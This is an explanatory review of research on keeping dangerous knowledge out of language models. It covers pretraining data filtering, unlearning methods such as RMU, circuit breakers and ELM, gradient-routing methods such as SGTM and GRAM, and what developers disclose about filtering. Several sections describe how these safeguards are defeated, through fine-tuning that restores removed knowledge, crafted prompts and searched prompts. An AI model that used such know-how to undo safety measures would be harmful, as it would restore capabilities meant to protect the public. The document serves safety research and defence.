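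They filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads, as well as whole documents. Medical text is scattered widely, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and misses medical passages in other documents.

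**Labelling tokens.** Nobody had a large set of documents with every medical token marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. This network learns to reconstruct a language model's activations from a large set of features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Many latents respond to a recognisable subject. In Gemma 2 9B, the language model they used, one latent responds to references to health and medical information.

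Another language model wrote a short description of each latent, and a third judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical latents. A token counted as medical if at least two of these latents were four standard deviations more active than usual. Tokens next to a medical token also counted if any medical latent was active on them, and they repeated this rule until no more tokens qualified. The rule was meant to label all of "insert the catheter" as medical, not just "catheter".

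Running Gemma on the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and used it to train a linear probe on the representations of two much smaller language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. The probe needs context from both sides of a word because "virus", for example, can refer to a disease or malicious software. It had an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for a probe on a larger off-the-shelf model.

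Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens, loss masking and token removal. With loss masking, the model still reads medical tokens as context, but its errors in predicting them don't affect its weights. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps sentences readable but lets the model learn something about medical words from their effect on the words that follow.

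### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured how well each model predicts medical articles, then calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing power used in that model's training. To match the largest model trained with document filtering, it would need about 1/30. Both filters became more effective as the models grew.

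These ratios can also be expressed as model sizes. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so computing power grew roughly with the square of the size. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering therefore performed about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the one with token removal about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. No model in the series was as small as 22 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation.

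Filtering is much more effective when it starts early in training. When Rathi and Radford began masking only after 40% of training, it was about a tenth as effective by the same measure.

They also compared how much token filtering and document filtering harmed the prediction of biology text, using 521-million-parameter models trained on data with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently did less harm.

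A later replication, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), makes this advantage less clear. It used the same medical setup and measured how well models predicted the correct answers to exam questions. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions. Token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01, so it removed more medical knowledge, but for both filters the increase on biology questions was about a third of the increase on medical ones. However, the filters weren't matched on how much medical knowledge they removed, and a document filter strict enough to remove as much as token filtering might have harmed biology more than token filtering did.

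### Answering medical questions

A model that predicts medical articles poorly may still have medical knowledge, especially after masking, which directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned their largest models to answer questions.

The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of multiple-choice questions based on medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

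The models also answered common health questions, and another language model graded the answers. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers about ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be relevant or coherent, though a figure caption gives up to 20 times and three times, respectively. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly mentioned contaminated food. The model with document filtering also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes, and the model with masking attributed the disease to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

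The models confidently made up these answers because filtering had removed the knowledge but not their tendency to answer. That may be acceptable for a dangerous subject, but a made-up answer to a medical question could hurt someone.

### When the labels are wrong

The classifier disagreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels contain errors of their own. To see how much mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions. If a classifier has accuracy a and one flips a share r of its decisions, the new error rate is

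1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

so flipping one decision in ten raises an 11% error rate to about 19%. Filtering became much less effective even with a small increase in errors. Further errors did progressively less additional damage, because the filter was already working poorly.

Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate for a weak classifier. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains. In the experiments, stricter filtering moved larger models closer to the ideal of knowing little about medicine and a lot about other subjects. It also made them worse at everything, so developers with a weak classifier need additional training to make up for the loss.

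Labels don't have to be very detailed, however. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of the text that contained it. The resulting filters were only slightly worse.

A good classifier may be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When a very small model labelled the training examples, a larger token classifier trained on them became more accurate than the small model, but a document classifier trained the same way became less accurate. This matters for advanced subjects, where developers may not have a labelling model more capable than the one they want to train.

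### Putting the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical articles until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they included an unfiltered model after unlearning with RMU, which scrambles a trained model's representations of the domain to be forgotten. With the largest models, restoring performance took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, 3 times as many after masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

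Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model had the highest loss, about three times that of the model trained with token removal. But its loss dropped steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. The filtered models' loss fell more gradually.

The slowdown of 7,000 times compares the filtered model with models trained from scratch. The advantage of 13 times is much smaller because someone who fine-tunes the filtered model starts with everything it has learned about language and biology, and needs to add only the knowledge that was filtered out.

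Relearning the filtered knowledge can take very little text in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi's models with about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical articles after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering, which is about 0.001% of the pretraining text. Their model with RMU needed 150,000, but it had also been trained on filtered data, so its result isn't comparable with Rathi and Radford's.

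The fine-tuning text was roughly the length of two novels, which is too short to contain all of medicine. The fine-tuned models probably matched the unfiltered model's prediction loss partly by learning the vocabulary and style of medical articles, so the match doesn't mean that they had recovered all the missing facts.

### Learning to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes a model bad at refusing dangerous requests, since it might not recognise what it has never seen. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried new questions of both kinds.

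The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked badly because the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Linear probes suggest why refusal is possible. They distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models' representations as in the unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But smaller models with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, which is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to treat its parts differently.

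This also shows why a probe for a subject is a poor test of whether filtering has removed the model's knowledge of that subject. A model can represent that a question is medical without knowing the answer.

The explanation may not extend to other kinds of filtering. Earlier studies cited by Rathi and Radford found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Toxic sentences usually consist of familiar words, so they can't be identified by vocabulary alone.

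### How knowledge gets through

Fragments of dangerous knowledge can remain in harmless documents. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from the small amounts of French that occasionally appeared in its English training documents. A document filter can remove such fragments only by discarding the whole document. Token filters are designed to catch them, but masked tokens remain in the model's context.

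Other dangerous text survives because the classifier misses it, and the amount can be large even if recall is high. If a dataset has 10 trillion tokens and 0.1% of them concern the forget domain, a filter with 99% recall leaves 100 million dangerous tokens. This is over 400 times the 230,000 tokens used in fine-tuning above. However, text scattered through pretraining probably has less effect than the same text concentrated at the end.

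Misses are especially serious if they affect an entire topic. A classifier that has never seen examples of one branch of virology may leave all of it in the data, even if its average recall is high. Glarou and Jaggi point out that they used the same classifier to select some of their test documents, so those documents may leave out the same topics. They also tested with outside articles and exam questions, which reduces the problem.

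Larger models may need fewer leftover examples to learn a subject. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse in models much larger than theirs. (One response is to design training so that it tolerates missed examples, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does.)

Even with a perfect filter, a model might work out the missing knowledge from text on related subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies in which language models inferred general facts from separate pieces of information in their training data. It lists as an open question whether models can, in practice, develop unsafe capabilities from text that has passed a filter. Rathi and Radford's experiments can't answer this, because their models were too small to do much scientific reasoning. The most capable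 current models can produce new scientific results, so they should be better at inferring the missing knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that filtering limits harmful capabilities more effectively when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* draws a similar contrast between broad domains and niche scientific topics. The model's ability to infer missing knowledge may also help explain this difference. If a developer removes one technique from the training data and keeps the rest of virology, the model still has most of what it needs to reconstruct the technique. Removing all of virology would prevent this, but it would also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

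Filtering also doesn't stop a model from getting dangerous information after training, such as from a document a user pastes into the prompt or from a web search. Rathi and Radford therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

### What developers say they filter

Some developers say they filter dangerous knowledge. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI described such filtering in the model card for the open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and had reused an existing CBRN filter.

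OpenAI's recent documents are vaguer. The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a "data processing pipeline", and the only specific purpose it gives is reducing personal information. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate document required by the European Union, states that the model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text and that OpenAI filtered its data "for quality and safety". To remove illegal content, OpenAI may use keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers. The summary doesn't state which dangerous subjects, if any, OpenAI filtered out, what thresholds it used, or how much text it removed.

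Anthropic published the CBRN experiment by Chen and colleagues, who don't say in their article whether any released model uses the filter. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" without listing any dangerous subjects. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes the training data similarly and gives "deduplication and classification" as examples. Classification could equally mean filtering out weapons knowledge or badly written web pages.

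Anthropic's release policy suggests that it relies on safeguards other than filtering for at least some dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a model trained on filtered data and reserving a fully capable one for trusted users. Anthropic also offers two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners, but both have the same weights, so filtering can't account for any difference between them. Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement. Anthropic may still have filtered some material from the two versions' shared training data.

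The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering that removed duplicates, sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data. The developer has not yet added detection of "individual harms" but plans to do so.

Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that large AI companies have the resources for this kind of filtering but keep quiet about their pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. California's disclosure law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data, but according to the commentary *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, it doesn't require them to say whether the data include information about biological weapons or what steps they took to filter it out.

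## Removing dangerous knowledge by acting on the model's internals

If a model has already learned dangerous knowledge, its developer can use filtering only by training a new model. Most alternatives are forms of unlearning, in which the developer trains the existing model further so that it loses the knowledge. The best-known methods train the model to change how it processes text from the domain to be forgotten. Newer methods start during pretraining and steer the knowledge into particular weights, which the developer can delete afterwards.

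### Scrambling activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both the WMDP questions and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Rathi and Radford compared with filtering. RMU needs a collection of forget text and a collection of retain text. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the developer picks a layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed. Training then minimises

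‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the model's activation at that layer, h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and c and α are numbers the developer chooses.

The forget term moves the activations for all forget text towards the same meaningless vector, so they carry little information that the later layers can use. The retain term keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. A smaller α makes the unlearning stronger but does more damage to the model's other capabilities.

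Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues developed from RMU, has a different purpose. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), they try to stop a model from producing harmful answers of any kind. Their forget text therefore consists of harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, because a request might trigger a refusal. The loss is

a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b · ‖h − h₀‖ on retain text

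where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The first term turns the activation away from its original direction. If the original activation was (3, 4), the term reaches zero at (4, −3), and turning further brings no additional benefit. The second term again preserves the activations for retain text. During training, a falls to half its starting value while b rises from zero to the same level, so the emphasis moves from disruption towards preservation.

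Circuit breaking cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's score on a conversation benchmark fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. The attacks manipulated the prompt or the activations but not the weights, so the result doesn't show how well circuit breaking withstands fine-tuning.

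### Using the model's own judgement

RMU specifies which activations to disrupt, but not what the model should write instead. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which defines a target for the output. ELM relies on a language model's ability to classify text. If a passage becomes much more probable after the words "written by a specialist in bioweapons", the model in effect classifies it as probably written by a specialist.

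ELM compares the model's predictions after an expert introduction with its predictions after a novice one. The target probability of each next word is proportional to

P(word) × (P(word | novice) / P(word | expert))^η

where η sets the strength. Suppose only two words could come next, a technical term and a vague one, and each has a probability of 50%. After the expert introduction, the technical term has a probability of 60%, and after the novice introduction, 20%. With η = 1, the two products are 0.5 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.17 and 0.5 × 0.8/0.4 = 1, so the technical term's target probability is about 14%.

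Training brings the model's predictions on forget text close to these targets and keeps its predictions on retain text close to the original ones. For smaller models, a third loss term trains the model on fluent text generated from the altered probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues train only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the early layers.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Guessing gives 25% on both.

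| Model | Method | Biosecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 64.4% | 58.5% |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 56.5% |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 82.7% | 80.8% |
| | ELM | 33.1% | 78.4% |

RMU and ELM performed similarly on Zephyr, but ELM did much better on Llama. Some of that difference may come from RMU's settings. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search for settings might have helped RMU in a separate test on the Harry Potter novels.

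They also report that ELM leaves the model more fluent when it writes about the erased subject. The Zephyr results support this: measured by another language model, the text's perplexity was 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU, compared with 6.0 for the original model (lower means more predictable text). On both Llama 3 8B models, however, RMU had the lower perplexity.

### Disruption without a guarantee

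LEACE also edits representations, but it comes with a proof that no linear predictor can recover the concept from the edited representations. RMU, circuit breaking and ELM instead train the weights until a loss is low, which does not prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

RMU doesn't hide the subject of a text. It pushes the model's activations on all forget text towards one vector, which should make it easier to detect with a probe that a passage is about virology. The training disrupts the steps between a question and its answer, but it can leave the weights that store the facts largely intact.

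Probing can also miss knowledge that is still in a model's weights, because a probe reads only the activations, which may no longer express it. Gandikota and colleagues found no trace of the erased knowledge when they trained linear probes on the layers of models treated with RMU or ELM, but attackers have extracted knowledge from RMU models with carefully written prompts.

### Retraining on some facts restores others

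Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter definition of removal. Information about a question is gone only if the unlearned weights would look the same had the answer been different. For example, nothing about the weights should depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. In the notation of information theory,

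I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the answer.

Nobody can directly compute whether a large model still holds the facts it was made to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger tested this with independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so if the model does well on the fifth group, it must have held those facts all along.

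They applied RMU and two other methods to Llama 3 8B, letting each lower accuracy on retain questions by at most 5%. Gradient difference trains the model to predict forget text badly and retain text well, and the third method trains it on wrong answers. They tested the methods on the dates, on a set of MMLU subjects and on a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy on the held-out facts that the original model reached after the same retraining.

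That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, 88% of that would be about 62%, which would preserve roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retain questions fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the accuracy on the dates.

The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never learned the birth years reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts like these, so they may overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

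The test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, since practising one part of a skill teaches the other parts.

### Distilling into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can retain traces of a capability even when it behaves almost exactly like a model that never learned it. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

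Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. All three models had behaved almost identically before fine-tuning, so the difference in learning speed had to come from their weights.

This suggested applying an ordinary unlearning method and then training a fresh model to copy the unlearned model's predictions, a process called distillation. The fresh model learns from the old model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that remains in the old model's weights but no longer shows in its outputs. Lee and colleagues tried this after gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which makes a model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. Distillation slowed relearning after all three, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data.

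The fresh model also inherits the faults of the unlearned one. One test tried to remove multiplication and division while preserving addition and subtraction. RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, whereas MaxEnt left 80% and 1.3%. After distillation, the RMU version was also less robust than the MaxEnt version.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper variant that only partly resets the weights:

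new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Distillation then repairs the damage. Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and setting α = β = 1 starts the model from scratch. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more training. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

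The evidence is weaker for a more realistic model, Gemma 2 2B, tested on the WMDP subjects. The variant slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the model needed more repair, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on.

### Recovery without the erased subject

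In all of these tests, the fine-tuning data came from the forget domain. Recent evidence from image generators shows that an erased concept can sometimes be recovered without such data. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased the concept of a gun from the image generator Stable Diffusion, using six earlier methods and one of their own, SHACE. They then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog, as a user might to generate pictures of a pet.

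The table shows how often test prompts still produced a gun, for four of the earlier methods and SHACE. The last two columns use prompts found by an automated search designed to defeat the erasure.

| Method | Before dog pictures | After | Searched prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
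| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Guns became more common on both measures for all six earlier methods. A third measure, based on another search for prompts, gave mixed results, and two of the six methods did better on it after fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues trace the recovery to attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions. Some heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. If the erasure has altered them, later fine-tuning tends to bring their outputs back towards the original model's. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched, so the erasure has to change other weights.

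The comparison runs support only part of this explanation. Protecting some of the network clearly helped, but it's less clear that the stable heads were special. Without any protected heads, the share of prompts that produced a gun rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning. Protecting 30 random heads limited the rise to 2 points, and protecting the 30 least stable heads limited it to 4, compared with 6 for SHACE. The choice of heads mattered more on the searched prompts, but mainly because SHACE's erasure was better before fine-tuning. Protecting random heads gave 34% before fine-tuning and 42% after it, compared with 10% and 16% for SHACE.

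Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the robustness of unlearning in language models also depends strongly on how researchers choose the components to train. This choice does not make relearning impossible. Li and colleagues state that SHACE offers no general guarantee against someone who fine-tunes the model on the erased concept.

### Storing the knowledge where it can be deleted

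Unlearning is difficult partly because a model's knowledge has spread through its weights by the time a developer tries to remove it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes controlling, from the start of training, where the model stores knowledge. Gradients determine how each weight changes during training, so a developer can choose which weights learn from which data by blocking some gradients for some examples.

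The resulting methods combine a data intervention with a change to the model's internals. Like filtering, they need labels, but the model still trains on the dangerous text. The labels determine which weights store what the model learns, and the developer then removes the dangerous knowledge by deleting the weights that hold it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* does this with selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in each block of the network for the forget domain, then treats training text in three ways:

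| Label | Weights used to predict the text | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Retain | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model can still function because it was trained on retain text without those weights.

SGTM tolerates missed examples because of how it treats uncertain text. Once the reserved weights start to specialise in the forget domain, they contribute much of the model's prediction on text from that domain. Much of what the model learns from that text is therefore stored in those weights, even when the text is unlabelled. This effect is called absorption.

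### Spanish stories and biology articles

The first test of SGTM used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers aimed to remove Spanish, and they deliberately put some of the Spanish stories among the uncertain texts. They reserved only 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per block for Spanish.

When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish text, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as perfect filtering would have, and better than a filter that missed the same text. But the SGTM model lost some ability in English. By the end of training, it predicted English about as well as the filtered model had after 80% of its training.

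To measure how much Spanish leaked into the other weights, the researchers calculated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same ability. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. A filter that misses the same text has 100% leakage by definition. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

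Gradient measurements partly support absorption. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems inconsistent with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

The second test was harder, since two separate languages are easy to tell apart. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and aimed to remove its knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier and had naturally occurring errors, since articles on other subjects also contain biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental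 science.

At any given level of general ability, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, because the model could still learn from articles on them. However, it slowed general learning by as much as wasting about 5% of the training compute would.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model, including one treated with RMU, on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did.

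| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM's result may look slightly better than it is, because the model was also somewhat weaker in general. The researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early to match SGTM's general ability, and the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages. Both models were too small to give useful results on WMDP, so all these findings concern how well the models predict text, not whether they could help someone make a weapon.

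### GRAM

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects and larger models. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every block for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the general weights only part of the time, with a probability of 50% in the main experiment. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but leaves more of that knowledge in the general weights, which the developer can't delete.

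During training on general text, the developer sometimes switches on a random module, so the model learns to work with or without the modules. The developer can later switch each module on or off. One model with four modules therefore offers 16 combinations of knowledge, each of which would otherwise require a separate training run on filtered data.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that the model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. They first tested GRAM on children's stories, treating four story topics as the sensitive subjects:

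| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performed almost the same as filtering. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because children's stories share so much of their language. Fine-tuning restored the MaxEnt model almost to the ordinary model's level, so unlearning had the same weakness that Deeb and Roger had found two years earlier.

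The next experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM again closely matched filtering, and it trained all five tested combinations with the compute of one run instead of five.

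Then Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. The filters treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered models learned from it. Their average compute ratio on the subjects to be removed was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, which used all its modules on unlabelled text. As with SGTM, the relevant module absorbed much of what the labels had missed.

### Growing from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

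Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. They compared GRAM with filtering, keeping virology as the only sensitive subject. At every size, the two methods had similar compute ratios on the removed subjects, and these ratios fell as the models grew. The models also recovered less when fine-tuned on those subjects.

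Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation for the growing gap. A small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning general features of language, which it can get from other text. A larger model has already learned those, so more of its improvement comes from virology itself, which a model without virology data can't match.

Several details limit what one can conclude from the trend. The fine-tuning always used about 500,000 tokens per subject, which is a smaller share of the training data for larger models, so part of the increase in robustness comes from the design of the test. Each method had only one training run at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology when its module was on, which the researchers attribute to their settings. The ratios compare each model with an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues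 point out in their summary that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects.

A simpler approach, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a low-rank adapter for each sensitive subject, did nearly as well as GRAM in most of these tests. GRAM has shown two clear advantages so far, each in one experiment. The adapters worked less well when several were active at once, and when half the labels were missing, their compute ratio was 0.85, the same as for filtering.

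The advantage with missing labels also depends on which labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed labels from half of the data, and the Spanish experiment likewise concealed a share of the text regardless of its content. In both, the reserved weights were trained on plenty of labelled examples similar to the unlabelled ones. A real classifier might miss an entire branch of virology, so the reserved weights might never learn enough about that branch to absorb the rest. The Wikipedia experiment gave encouraging results with natural labelling errors, but Roland and colleagues list errors that depend on the data as a question for future work.

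Even with better labels, no division of the weights can cleanly separate virology from general biology if both depend on the same knowledge. Filtering has the same problem. It's also unknown whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which might spread the knowledge again. Anthropic collaborated on GRAM but has not applied it to its production models.

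## How much fine-tuning restores removed knowledge

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model on the subject the developer removed. The comparisons so far ranked methods within a single experiment, but figures from different experiments are much harder to compare. For filtered models alone, estimates of the fine-tuning needed to restore the removed knowledge range from 100,000 tokens to about a billion.

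### What recovery cost measures

The recovery cost of a model is the least fine-tuning that brings it back to a chosen level of performance in the forget domain. If L(t) is the model's loss after fine-tuning on t tokens, and L* is the loss it has to reach, the recovery cost is

the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ L*

Researchers also count it in training steps, arithmetic operations or dollars. In any unit, the result depends on how they set up the test.

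One choice in measuring restored knowledge is whether to use text loss or accuracy on questions. Text loss, the error in predicting articles on the subject, partly reflects vocabulary and style. Accuracy depends more on facts, although a model can also raise it by getting better at guessing.

Fine-tuning on text that resembles the test questions should restore performance faster than fine-tuning on loosely related text. Harmless text from outside the forget domain can bring back only what the model still holds, so it can be used to test whether any of the removed knowledge remains. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal result, in which a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten text doesn't recover it after harmless fine-tuning. Unlearned models tend to recover some of the text.

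The target level of performance usually comes from a reference model that had the same training without the removal. A single target doesn't show how performance recovers before that point. Two models may reach it after the same number of tokens even if one regained most of its performance almost at once and the other only near the end. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead defines a measure as an integral over the whole course of relearning and approximates it with a limited number of steps. The paper's proof that this measure has an upper limit assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks generally don't have.

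The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore removed knowledge is the least that any possible attack would need, and nobody can try every attack. An attack that succeeds gives an upper limit on this amount, while one that fails shows only that it was too weak or too short.

### Ten thousand steps against a filtered model

*Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, includes a fine-tuning attack of about 10,000 steps. The longest of ten earlier attacks that EleutherAI lists ran for 3,000 steps.

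EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and instructions. The filter had two stages:

- **Keywords.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget collection. EleutherAI dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A document that contained at least two of them went to the next stage, and about 92% of web documents passed without further review.
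- **A classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled documents, read the remaining 8% and approved those it judged harmless.

The full procedure used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In tests, the keyword stage flagged 98% of the target documents, but on a test set that included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

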